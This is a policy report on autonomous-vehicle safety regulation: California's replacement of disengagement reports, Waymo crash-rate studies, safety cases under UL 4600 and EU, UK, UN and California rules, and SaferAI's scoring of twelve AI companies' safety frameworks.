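From 2014 until 2026, California required companies testing automated vehicles on its roads to report their disengagements and mileage every year. They also had to report collisions within ten days. The last full set of disengagement reports covers more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). Vehicles drove nearly half of those miles with no driver on board.

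The state's former rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the automated mode when the technology had detected a failure or when safe operation required the test driver to take over immediately. The company had to decide whether safety had required the takeover. If a driver took over near a school because children were playing by the road, one company could count this as a disengagement, while another could leave it out as a precaution.

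In its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), the DMV described the rule more broadly than the rule's text does, writing that companies had to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". Apple's figures show how much the definition matters. Apple averaged 1.1 miles between disengagements, but it had narrowed its criteria partway through the reporting year, and it told the DMV that it had since recorded only 28 "important" disengagements in about 56,000 miles, or one every 2,000 miles. Improvements to the cars over a few months could not plausibly explain a difference of almost 2,000 times.

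Even with a common definition, the figures would not have ranked companies fairly, because companies tested on different roads and the reports left out simulation, private tracks and other states. The reports also left out commercial service, which needs a deployment permit instead of a testing permit. Waymo's commercial driving in California, by far the largest such operation in the state, therefore produced no disengagement figures. Earlier analyses cited by Lin and colleagues also found substantial differences in how manufacturers reported. The DMV eventually concluded that disengagements did not provide meaningful safety insights and dropped the reporting requirement.

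### What California requires now

The replacement rules took effect on 28 April 2026, the day the DMV announced them in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). They require five main kinds of data:

| Report | What the company must report | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A person takes over because a malfunction stops the system driving reliably | Testing with a driver, and deployment |
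| Immobilization | A driverless vehicle stops in a traffic lane and someone has to drive or retrieve it | Driverless testing and deployment |
| Hard braking | Speed falls by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), with strong deceleration for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Testing only |
| Mileage | Total miles travelled | Testing and deployment |
| Crashes | The same information as the federal order, in the same format | Testing and deployment |

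Braking counts as hard when the vehicle decelerates by more than 5 metres per second squared, about half the acceleration of gravity. A computer can identify hard braking from the vehicle's logs without anyone deciding whether it was necessary. The company must also report where the vehicle braked and what its software identified as the reason. An immobilization report includes how long the vehicle was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. Until now the DMV has learned of such stops mainly from social media and the news, as it did when a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo cars stopped in the road in December 2025.

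Companies still have to judge what counts as a system failure. If a working sensor detects a pedestrian but the software wrongly predicts that she will stay on the kerb, a test driver may have to brake. The company could argue that it has no failure to report because nothing malfunctioned. The old definition would have covered that takeover because it was necessary for safety. The new rule excludes many routine events from the data, but it may also exclude some of the most informative ones.

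The draft California rules that Transport Topics described in *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* would require more frequent reports than before, with companies reporting system failures monthly during testing and quarterly during deployment. Companies would also still have to report crashes if the federal government withdrew its own order, which is close to IIHS's request for crash data that did not depend on the federal government.

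Police can now create their own record when they see an automated vehicle break a traffic rule. The officer can issue a notice of noncompliance, which the company must send to the DMV within 72 hours. Inside Global Tech gives July 2026 as the start date for this power, while the Assembly paper gives January. Hiding a violation would be risky for the company because the officer also knows about it.

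The rules also set minimum test mileages. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a developer of ordinary-sized cars to test for at least 50,000 miles before it applies to deploy them. Even with no crashes in those miles, the 95% upper limit on the crash rate would be 60 per million miles, more than 30 times the human rate of reported crashes. The minimum gives the DMV some data to examine alongside the developer's safety case, but it can't show that the car is as safe as a human driver.

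Unlike the old reports, the new data covers commercial service and includes the miles needed to calculate a rate. How much the public gains will depend on what the DMV publishes.

### A ranking that reverses

Several commenters asked NHTSA in 2026 to collect mileage as well. The agency refused because this would change the order's focus and add to companies' work. It described the order as an early-warning system for defects and noted that it can request mileage during an investigation. A single alarming crash may be enough for an early warning, but comparing how dangerous two fleets are requires knowing how far each has driven.

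Uber's test cars had killed one person when the company stopped testing in March 2018. Automated-vehicle companies reported two deaths to NHTSA between 2021 and June 2026, according to the Assembly paper. By number of deaths alone, Uber's record looks better than that of all the later companies combined.

Uber's cars had driven at most 560,000 miles on the Tempe route where the crash happened, which gives a rate of about 1.8 deaths per million miles. Waymo alone drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. Even if the other companies had driven no miles, two deaths over that distance would be 0.03 per million miles. Uber's rate is about 55 times higher, which reverses the ranking.

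The comparison is rough. Uber also tested elsewhere, so its true death rate was lower. But to match the later companies, Uber would have had to drive about 31 million miles with only that one death, and even Waymo had driven only a little over 20 million miles on public roads by 2020. Three deaths are too few to measure the size of the gap, and a count of deaths does not show who caused them.

### Waymo's miles compared with human drivers

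Researchers at Waymo have done the most detailed work of this kind. Lin and colleagues cite an early study by Kusano and colleagues that covered 7.14 million driverless miles. In 2025 Kusano and colleagues extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles, driven through January of that year. They compared crashes in NHTSA's public files with human crash rates for the same cities, road types and vehicle types. Waymo's rates were significantly lower for crashes with any reported injury, crashes with an airbag deployment, and crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse.

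The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer of these crashes with a reported injury than the human benchmark (confidence interval 87% to 99%), and 91% fewer with an airbag deployment (76% to 98%).

The mileage is still too small to compare deaths, because human drivers would have been involved in only about 0.7 deaths over the same distance. Waymo's fleet has also grown quickly since early 2025, and results from then may not hold for newer software or new cities.

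All the researchers worked for Waymo, which also supplied the mileage. An outsider can download the crash reports, recalculate the crash rate and compare it with a different human benchmark, but has to trust Waymo's mileage figure. Waymo faces a federal penalty if it files a false crash report, but the penalty does not cover a mileage figure on its website.

Insurance claims offer a partial check, because the people who make them have no reason to protect the company. In 2024, Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared claims from 25.3 million driverless Waymo miles with claims against human drivers. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. It had only nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims, so the percentages are less precise than they look. The study is a useful second source of data, but Waymo staff co-wrote it, so it is not an independent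 replication.

People outside the company, including Cummings in 2023 and Chen and Shladover in 2024, have also used the federal crash reports. A full replication would need an outside count of the miles driven. California's new mileage reports could help, since a company that misreports to the DMV risks its permit.

### The RAVE checklist

Such studies involve many choices that can change the result. In January 2024, specialists from industry, insurance and universities met in Washington to agree on good practice. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) presents the resulting fifteen recommendations for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE), the comparison of automated fleets with a benchmark after deployment. Its authors include staff of Waymo and Cruise, whose vehicles such studies evaluate, and researchers from IIHS and several universities.

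Much of the checklist concerns making crash data for human drivers and automated fleets comparable. Human drivers leave many crashes unreported, including about a third of those with injuries. Researchers can reduce this bias by counting only crashes in which an airbag deployed, since that does not depend on anyone's decision to call the police. They can also read each crash narrative and judge whether an ordinary driver would have reported the crash, as Teoh and Kidd did in a 2017 study, but this is impossible when a company withholds its narratives. Where some bias remains, the checklist recommends testing how much it matters or choosing the assumption that makes the automated fleet look worse.

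Authors should also describe the deployment, cite their data and document each step well enough for someone with the same data to repeat it. They should be cautious about using minor crashes to predict serious ones, because the causes often differ, so a fleet with few minor crashes may still have a rare fault that causes a fatal one.

One recommendation is to report crashes per mile instead of miles per crash, because equal gains in miles per crash can prevent different numbers of crashes. If a fleet improves from one million to two million miles per crash, it has five crashes over ten million miles instead of ten. If it then improves to three million miles per crash, it has about 3.3 crashes over the same distance, so the second improvement prevents fewer than two.

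The checklist improves a study's methods, but a researcher could follow all fifteen recommendations and still use inaccurate data, such as a wrong mileage figure.

### Why companies don't share more

Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *My Precious Crash Data*, interviewed twelve employees of self-driving companies who work with crash and near-crash records. They wanted to know why companies rarely share such data beyond what the law requires, even though suitable tools exist.

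The interviewees gave two main reasons. First, choosing, labelling and organizing the records takes a lot of work, and the result can reveal how a company builds and improves its software, so even sharing within a company can cause disputes. Second, they regarded knowledge about safety as a competitive advantage that belonged to their company rather than something the public should have. Better file-sharing software would not change either view, so Sandhaus and colleagues treat the problem mainly as one of incentives.

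The case for sharing is strongest for rare hazards. A developer that has seen an unusual crash can train and test its software on it, while its competitors may have to wait until their own cars meet the same situation. Federal investigators published the details of the Tempe crash, so other companies could learn how Uber's software had lost track of a pedestrian. Most crashes and near-crashes never get such an investigation. Regulators and academic researchers also need detailed records to work out why a crash happened, but official forms usually lack details such as the vehicle's path.

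The companies' objection is still partly valid. If one company pays to collect and label thousands of near-crashes and then has to give them away, its competitors benefit without sharing the cost, and it may collect fewer in future. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest ways to address this, including paying for the work, using universities as intermediaries, and creating a shared virtual test site. A company could add a dangerous road situation to the test site without revealing how its software handles it.

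Twelve interviews can't show how common these attitudes are, and the people who handle the data may not be the ones who decide whether to release it. The interviewees' reasons for withholding data also apply much more to detailed recordings than to totals such as monthly mileage. Companies that operate in California now have to compile their mileage anyway, so neither secrecy nor cost is a strong reason to keep it from the public.

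NHTSA may yet require exposure data, such as miles driven, which it has so far declined to collect. The Office of Management and Budget lists a planned NHTSA rule on assessing the performance of automated driving systems, under which the agency would identify "metrics to predict and to track safety outcomes". Any crash rate among those metrics would need exposure data.

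## Safety cases and audits required of vehicle developers

Crash and mileage reports become useful only once vehicles are on the road. Before then, a regulator deciding whether to allow a new robotaxi must judge a prediction about how it will drive, and several regulators now want developers to support that prediction with a safety case. In April 2026, California made a safety case compulsory for permits. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the typical Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment (VSSA) as a "high-level narrative".

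In a safety case, a company must state a conclusion and show how the evidence supports it, whereas in a summary it can choose its best points. A competent reader of a safety case can therefore see where a step in the argument is missing. If that reader issues the permits, the company may have to fill the gap before it can operate.

### A pedestrian at night

HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a report for the British transport department on low-speed automated vehicles, proposed that developers give the regulator several kinds of evidence and a "safety argument" explaining why, taken together, they support the claim. An invented example, for a car that must stop for someone crossing a dark street, might look like this:

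- *Claim.* At up to 30 mph on the mapped streets of one town, version 4.1 of the system stops before it hits a pedestrian who crosses at night.
- *Argument.* The car needs 20 metres to stop and detects pedestrians at least 25 metres away, so it can stop in time.
- *Evidence.* The company has measured the car's braking on a test track. It has also staged 3,000 night-time crossings with dummies, and the car detected every dummy at 25 metres or more.
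- *Assumptions.* The road is dry, nothing hides the pedestrian, and the car starts to brake within half a second of detection.

A reviewer can check the stopping distance, which is vt + v²/2a, where v is the speed, t the delay before braking and a the deceleration. At 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second, the car travels 6.7 metres in half a second. If it then slows at 7 metres per second squared, it needs another 12.8 metres to stop, or 19.5 in total. On a wet road it might manage only 4 metres per second squared, which raises the total to about 29 metres. The car would then detect the pedestrian too late, even though every test result in the safety case is accurate. The company would have to lower the speed, improve the sensors or keep the car off wet roads.

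Even after the 3,000 crossings, the rate of late detections could still be as high as one per thousand crossings, based on the formula of 3 divided by the number of trials. That limit applies only under the conditions of the test, and someone still has to decide whether the rate is low enough.

VSSAs give much less detail. Waymo's 2020 document lists yielding to pedestrians at crosswalks among the skills Waymo tests, but gives no speeds or detection distances, so readers can't use it to repeat the calculation for a Waymo car.

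The crash in Tempe shows why a complete safety argument has to cover every step from detection to braking. Uber could truthfully have claimed that its sensors detected pedestrians in the dark, but the failure was in what its software did after detection.

HORIBA MIRA recommends recording a failure whenever a vehicle fails to detect a pedestrian, even if the pedestrian never steps into its path. Developers can then find faults without waiting for a collision or near-collision. HORIBA MIRA also recommends tying approval to particular routes or areas, so a company that had tested only in Greenwich and Coventry could not get approval for a route in Milton Keynes. This guards against the domain mismatch that Lin and colleagues describe.

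### What UL 4600 asks for

The best-known standard for writing such a case is UL 4600, which the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories published in April 2020. The idea came from an event the organisation held a month after the Tempe crash. According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, the 281-page document does not prescribe technology or test benchmarks. Phil Koopman, its lead technical contributor, described the work as "standardizing the safety case".

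Most of UL 4600 is a long list of hazards and pitfalls that a developer should consider, from lightning striking a moving vehicle to black tyre treads on fresh black asphalt. Each clause sets a requirement, followed by prompts that range from mandatory to recommended. A developer can skip items that are irrelevant to its vehicle. In the pedestrian example, such a list might lead the company to consider wet roads, but the company would still choose the sensors and design the tests. Two companies could therefore both follow the standard while accepting different levels of risk.

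To conform to UL 4600, a company audits itself and then obtains an independent assessment. The assessor may be one of its own employees, although Koopman encourages companies to use an outside body. The company gets no special certificate and need not announce the result. "The only people that know about it are the people in the room," he said. The standard can therefore improve a safety case without making it easier for the public to check.

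### Four sets of rules

The European Union, the United Kingdom, the United Nations and California have rules that go further than a voluntary standard, but only the EU's and California's were fully in operation in early December 2026.

| Rules | Who sees the safety case | Who checks it | What the public gets | If it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, since 2022 | A national approval authority | The authority, or a technical service it appoints | No general right to see it | National penalties and possible loss of approval; EU fines of up to €30,000 per vehicle |
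| UK, full start expected in late 2027 | The transport department and its agencies | The same bodies | An annual government report on how automated vehicles perform | Criminal offences, and possible loss of authorisation |
| UN, adopted in June 2026 | Depends on the country | National authorities, with an audit of safety management | Depends on national law | Depends on national law |
| California, since April 2026 | The DMV and any experts it consults | The DMV | Notice of deployment applications | Possible suspension or loss of the permit |

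Under the EU's type-approval system, an authority must approve a vehicle design before the manufacturer can sell it, whereas American carmakers certify their own vehicles. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 requires the manufacturer of a fully automated vehicle to document its "safety concept", which serves much the same purpose as a safety case. The authority or its technical service assesses that document, tests the vehicle and audits the company's safety management system. Member states must penalise false declarations made during approval. They can still decide whether and where automated services may operate on their roads.

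A safety management system is a company's set of procedures for finding and controlling risks and for assigning responsibility for each one. An audit of this system covers the organisation as well as the vehicle. Such an audit could have found the neglected camera checks at Uber.

The British system will have three stages: type approval, authorisation to drive without a human driver, and regulation in use (Lewis Silkin, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the framework but leaves much of the detail to later regulations. The UK government's *Automated Vehicles* consultation says ministers must have particular regard to a statement of safety principles when they decide on authorisation. The government proposed ten principles in June 2026. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* says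 the aim is safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers, and that full implementation is expected in the second half of 2027.

The Act also contains the clearest penalty for a false safety case. Section 24 makes it an offence for a company to give the authorities false or misleading safety-relevant information, or to withhold safety-relevant information it has a duty to provide. Senior managers can also be liable. Section 25 creates an aggravated offence, with up to 14 years in prison, if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. The withholding offence covers the kind of omission Cruise made in its crash reports. No court has applied either section to an authorised vehicle yet, because the authorisation scheme has not started.

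On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted its regulation on automated driving systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The March session report, reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, describes two parallel texts that depend heavily on the safety case, the management system and reports from vehicles in use. The draft's standard was "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

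Manufacturers must also show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible, as UN News (2026) reports. Under such a rule, Waabi would have to support its claim that simulation prepares a truck for "any scenario". But the UN can't enforce the rules itself. One of the two texts is a Global Technical Regulation, which takes effect through each country's own rulemaking, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, Sidley. The other is for countries that recognise each other's type approvals, and a new regulation of that kind normally comes into force no sooner than six months after notification.

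### California's version

Under a rule already in force, the California DMV requires a "comprehensive description" rather than the full safety case. The description must cover malfunctions, hazards that arise when the system works as designed, AI safety, cybersecurity and operations. It must also address 14 areas of core safety information, and the company must justify leaving any of them out, which the writer of a VSSA does not have to do.

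The company describes how its evidence supports the case but does not submit all of it, because it may be "highly technical and voluminous", as the California DMV put it. In the pedestrian example, the company would tell the DMV about the 3,000 staged crossings and why it thinks they are enough, but would not automatically send the logs. The DMV can ask for more information. HORIBA MIRA similarly proposed giving the regulator a report on the safety case, since the complete file might be impractical to scrutinise.

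Before granting a deployment permit, the DMV must be satisfied that testing shows no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules don't define. The company must also certify that it is "satisfied" that its vehicles are safe, which is nearly impossible to disprove because it is a statement of opinion. The rules on data recorders are more useful to an investigator. Each deployed vehicle must store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, in a form that a commercially available tool can read, and the data must be kept for three years.

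Developers must also update the safety case when their service changes, whereas a VSSA can stay unchanged for years. According to Covington, seven kinds of change, from a new level of automation to different days of operation, require a permit modification, which brings further safety-case and mileage requirements.

A company can lose its permit for lying to the DMV, which suspended Cruise in 2023 partly on the grounds that the company had misrepresented safety information. But California's new system may not last in its present form. Covington reports that the state's Teamsters union has vowed legal action and that leading politicians have promised to overturn the rules.

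### Federal proposals

No federal rule in the United States requires a safety case. NHTSA instead plans to identify "behavioral competencies", driving tasks that a vehicle must be able to perform, and to set objective, repeatable tests for them. It scheduled its first request for public comment for October 2026, and its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wants to finish the rule before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Morrison said a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle passes.

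If NHTSA publishes its tests, anyone with a vehicle and a test track could repeat them. This is a great advantage over a confidential argument. Waymo's 2020 VSSA listed responding to school buses as a skill the company tested, but by July 2026 Waymo was under scrutiny because its cars had repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. A public test with a pass mark would have let outsiders check this skill before the cars drove near children. But a fixed set of tests covers only the situations its designers thought of, and a company can tune its software to pass them. A regulator would learn more from a test result together with an argument about everything the test leaves out.

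The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill proposed in Congress, would require manufacturers to develop a safety case and make it available to regulators, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. Smart Cities Dive reports that Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected to the draft because it did not require companies to submit their safety cases routinely. NHTSA might therefore see one only when it asked, perhaps after a crash. In his testimony, Brooks (2026) also said that the draft would allow commercial deployment without even a minimal federal safety evaluation, and would require less crash reporting than NHTSA already does.

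The bill advanced by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February 2026 (Briceno, 2026). The vote took place in a subcommittee (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2026), so the bill still needed the full committee's approval. It would override some state rules. If California's were among them, the bill could replace a safety case that a regulator reviews before deployment with one that a regulator may never read.

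A separate roads and transport bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, has more support. The House transport committee approved it 62 to 2 on 22 May 2026. It would create the first federal framework for automated commercial vehicles that cross state lines. In June, Holland & Knight (2026) thought it was uncertain whether the House would agree on wider legislation or whether the Senate would take up the subject at all. Bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

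### Lessons from offshore oil

The offshore oil industry has argued about safety cases for much longer. Britain introduced them for North Sea platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, and the American debate revived after the 2010 blowout in the Gulf of Mexico. The main criticisms of safety cases there apply to vehicles too.

*Explaining "Safety Case"* (Hopkins, 2012) supports the use of safety cases but warns that they work only with a competent, independent and well-funded regulator. Its example of failure is a British military Nimrod aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The Air Force had approved the aircraft's safety case internally, and no outside regulator had challenged it. The case had missed the hazards that led to the crash, and the official review called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". An in-house assessor under UL 4600 could likewise approve a safety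 case that misses serious hazards.

Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, warned more broadly of confirmation bias, since people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She also wrote that accident rates had been much higher in some industries with safety cases, including offshore oil. Wilkinson, in *A review of “The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation”*, replied that she gave no source for the accident rates and that North Sea data did not support her claim. He agreed that bias was a danger and thought the remedy was for the regulator to challenge safety cases rigorously. Wilkinson had helped to develop the British system, so he was not a neutral judge, but he conceded that there was little rigorous evidence either way. Major accidents are rare, and it is hard to show that a safety case prevented one. The study he relied on,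 a 2003 literature review, found good support for the view that safety cases helped companies identify and control hazards, but mixed opinions on whether they improved safety culture.

California's DMV can consult outside experts but doesn't have to. The $3,275 fee for processing a deployment application would probably cover only a few days of a specialist's time. If the DMV has no other money for expert review, it could approve well-written documents without testing their arguments. Hopkins adds that inspectors must also visit the company to check that the precautions described in its safety case are working, which requires people who can talk to company risk managers as equals and are paid accordingly.

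Hopkins argues that a general legal duty can strengthen a regulator. British offshore operators must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, so the regulator can reject a poor precaution even when no specific rule forbids it. In the United States, by contrast, BP contested a proposed $87 million fine over its Texas City refinery partly on the ground that the relevant industry standard was only a "recommended practice". But courts have spent decades working out what the British duty means in particular cases, and California's new and similarly vague term, "unreasonable risk", has no such history in this setting.

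Secrecy is harder to fix, because better staff at the regulator would not let the public see more. Commenters in California worried instead that outside experts might leak trade secrets, and the DMV promised to include confidentiality terms in the experts' contracts. The offshore system offers a partial substitute for publication. Employers must involve workers in preparing the safety case, and inspectors must consult workforce representatives, although unions often complain that this works badly. An inspector who consulted Uber's operators might have learned that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

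Regulators could also publish part of each case, such as the claim and the assumptions. In the pedestrian example, these reveal almost nothing about how the software works, but they would let a resident who saw the car driving at 30 mph in heavy rain know that the company had gone beyond what it had shown to be safe.

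## What AI safety frameworks commit companies to

Unlike developers who want to deploy driverless cars in California, AI companies did not need a regulator's approval for their safety frameworks, so each decided how much to promise. Nobody seems to have studied vehicle self-assessments closely, but researchers have scored all twelve frameworks that METR counted in December 2025 against the same criteria. The scores are low, largely because the companies leave the most important decisions to their own later judgement.

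### How researchers mark a framework

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed an early scheme for grading the frameworks on seven criteria, broken down into 21 indicators. Graders give each criterion a mark from A to F. The marks could come from a survey, an audit or a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the others'.

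The most detailed marking since then comes from SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management. In July 2025 it released ratings based on 65 criteria, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). That December it published a study of all twelve frameworks, which it revised in March 2026. Its criteria adapt risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and they fall into four groups with equal weight:

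- *Risk identification*: how the company finds dangers and works out how they could lead to harm.
- *Risk analysis and evaluation*: how much risk it will accept, and which thresholds it sets to stay within that limit.
- *Risk treatment*: its security and safeguards, and its checks that they keep working.
- *Risk governance*: who makes the decisions, and who can challenge them.

SaferAI's researchers scored 12 companies on 65 criteria. They assessed only the frameworks, not system cards or research papers, because they wanted to know what each company had promised to keep doing. Each score is 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, where 0% means the company does not mention the subject and 100% means its treatment could hardly be better. A company scores higher for saying it "will" do something than for saying it "may".

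One criterion is whether the company has defined, at least in words, its risk tolerance, which is the most risk it is willing to accept. A company could do this with a number of deaths for biological weapons, an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks, or a description of an outcome it would not accept. The tolerance should cover every kind of risk in the company's framework. Meta got the highest mark, 75%, for listing the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from fraud and scams. xAI got 50%. It gave figures for misuse (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but no tolerance for losing control of an AI system. Google DeepMind got 10% because it linked its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining those terms.

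This criterion makes up about 2.3% of the total score, so Meta's 75% adds 1.75 points to its total and Google DeepMind's 10% adds about 0.2. Meta finished only one point ahead of Google DeepMind. If SaferAI had given Meta 50% on this criterion, Meta would have lost about 0.6 points, and two such changes could reverse the order of the two companies. Two researchers checked all the marks for consistency, but SaferAI acknowledges that reasonable people could disagree about whether a passage meets a criterion. Small gaps in the ranking are therefore weak evidence that one company's framework is better than another's.

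### The scores

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
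| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| **Median** | **18%** | **20%** | **21%** | **16%** | **17%** |
| **Best mark on every criterion** | **54%** | **75%** | **54%** | **47%** | **39%** |

The last row describes a hypothetical company that matches the best of the twelve on each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median. Comparing the companies with this benchmark is fairer to them than comparing them with nuclear power, because each of these promises already appears in at least one AI company's framework.

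The best marks on each criterion don't show that one company could keep all of those commitments at once. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best mark went to a company outside the five that SaferAI regards as leaders: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. Some of the companies outside that group may have written better policies. But a strict promise about dangerous models is also easier to make if the company is unlikely to build one soon.

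### How much risk, and which risks

None of the twelve companies states what probability of disaster it would consider unacceptable. OpenAI comes fairly close to defining the size of the harm, describing severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. But it doesn't say whether it would accept a one-in-a-hundred chance of such harm each year, or only one in a million. SaferAI's example of a tolerance that specifies both likelihood and size is a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage.

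In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared five AI frameworks with international risk management standards and with practice in older industries. They note that the aviation industry allows fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flying. AI companies usually set thresholds for what a model can do, without stating how likely harm becomes when a model crosses one. It is also unclear whether a company's thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons represent similar levels of risk.

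No company sets a measurable target for its safeguards either, such as allowing at most 1% of "jailbreaks" (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions) to succeed. Such a target would be fairly easy to test. If about 300 independent attempts all failed, the company could conclude with 95% confidence that the success rate is no higher than 1% (3 divided by the number of attempts). Without a target, a company can run the same 300 attempts, see a few succeed, and decide afterwards that the safeguard is good enough.

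Most of the companies track between two and four kinds of risk, and few explain why they left others out. Cohere is an exception, excluding nuclear and radiological risks and the risk of AI systems copying themselves because it considers the research on them too immature. Readers can judge that reason for themselves. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Requiring a risk to be measurable could exclude some of the least understood dangers.

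Nine companies got 0% for looking for previously unknown kinds of risk before release, and Amazon, G42 and NVIDIA got only 10%. Ziosi and colleagues also noticed that frameworks usually start from a fixed list of risks, whereas risk management standards describe a procedure for finding them. Uber's test car in Tempe failed partly because the company had not designed its software to expect jaywalkers, and an AI company that tests only for the dangers on its list could likewise miss a danger it had not listed. Meta's plans to look for new risks once a model is in use scored better, at 63%. They include workshops with experts, but Meta does not commit to holding these at fixed intervals.

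### "May consider" and "as appropriate"

Many passages in the frameworks look like commitments but leave the company free to do nothing. A company that writes that it "may consider" a pause keeps its word whether it pauses or not. "As appropriate" has a similar effect, because the company decides what is appropriate. The frameworks also contain much more definite language, sometimes from the same company:

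| Subject | Vague wording | More precise wording |
|---|---|---|
| AI that speeds up AI research | Google DeepMind: "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | OpenAI: a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Security | xAI: "appropriate information security standards" | Amazon: named encryption standards, including AES-256 |
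| Outside review | G42: expert advice on tests and safeguards "as deemed appropriate" | G42: an external audit of compliance every year |
| Stopping | xAI: "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" | OpenAI: will "halt further development" at its Critical thresholds |
| Repeating tests | Cohere: no schedule | Naver: every three months, or sooner if performance increases sixfold |

Google DeepMind's wording used to be more precise, since an earlier version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example.

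Outsiders can't always check a promise, even when it is precisely worded. OpenAI's threshold for faster research depends on how quickly it improves its own models, which outsiders can't measure without the company's records. An auditor could easily confirm that Amazon uses AES-256 encryption, but that would not show whether a model is dangerous. G42's annual audit is probably the most useful of these promises to an outsider, because it is clear whether an audit has taken place, and the auditor can also check other promises.

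Some commitments also depend on what other companies do. Meta's strictest threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta lists. If a competitor's model already gave the same help, Meta's model would not meet that condition, however dangerous it was. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor had reached the same level of capability without equivalent protections. A competitor's release can therefore change what these commitments require, even if their text stays the same.

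Companies have a serious argument for these conditions. GovAI reports that Anthropic justified rewriting its policy in February 2026 mainly by arguing that catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do. If one careful company stops while the others continue, the world may be no safer, and that company loses its influence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a company whose competitors use weaker safeguards. But if every company measures itself against the others, they can all lower their standards without any of them breaking a promise.

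Some of the commitments METR counts scored poorly with SaferAI. None of the eight companies with conditions for halting development got more than 50% for how clearly it had committed to stopping, and Google DeepMind got 10%. METR also credits nine companies with stating when or how often they test, but SaferAI gave three of them (OpenAI, Meta and Amazon) 0% because it was looking for a commitment to repeat the tests regularly. A company can promise to test before release without promising to test again when users find new ways to get more out of the model.

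### Who can overrule the company's leaders

Promises about governance should be the easiest to write precisely, because a company either has a risk officer or doesn't, and appointing one requires no new scientific methods. A hypothetical company that combined the real companies' best marks would score 75% on governance, its highest result in any group, but the median for the real companies is 20%.

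Anthropic is the only one of the twelve companies with a clearly defined executive in charge of AI risk, its Responsible Scaling Officer. Only G42 has a dedicated risk committee at management level. OpenAI and Naver each describe a board committee with a role in decisions about risk. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions by the company's leaders, and the board can reverse those decisions. OpenAI also has an internal Safety Advisory Group that reviews test results and recommends what to do, but the leaders can decide without it.

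Internal audit, in which staff independent of management check whether a company follows its own rules, is standard in banking. Seven of the twelve AI companies, including OpenAI and Meta, do not mention it in their frameworks. SaferAI gave Microsoft the highest mark, 50%, for placing its framework under the company's existing internal audit, but could not tell whether those auditors would examine the risks or only the paperwork.

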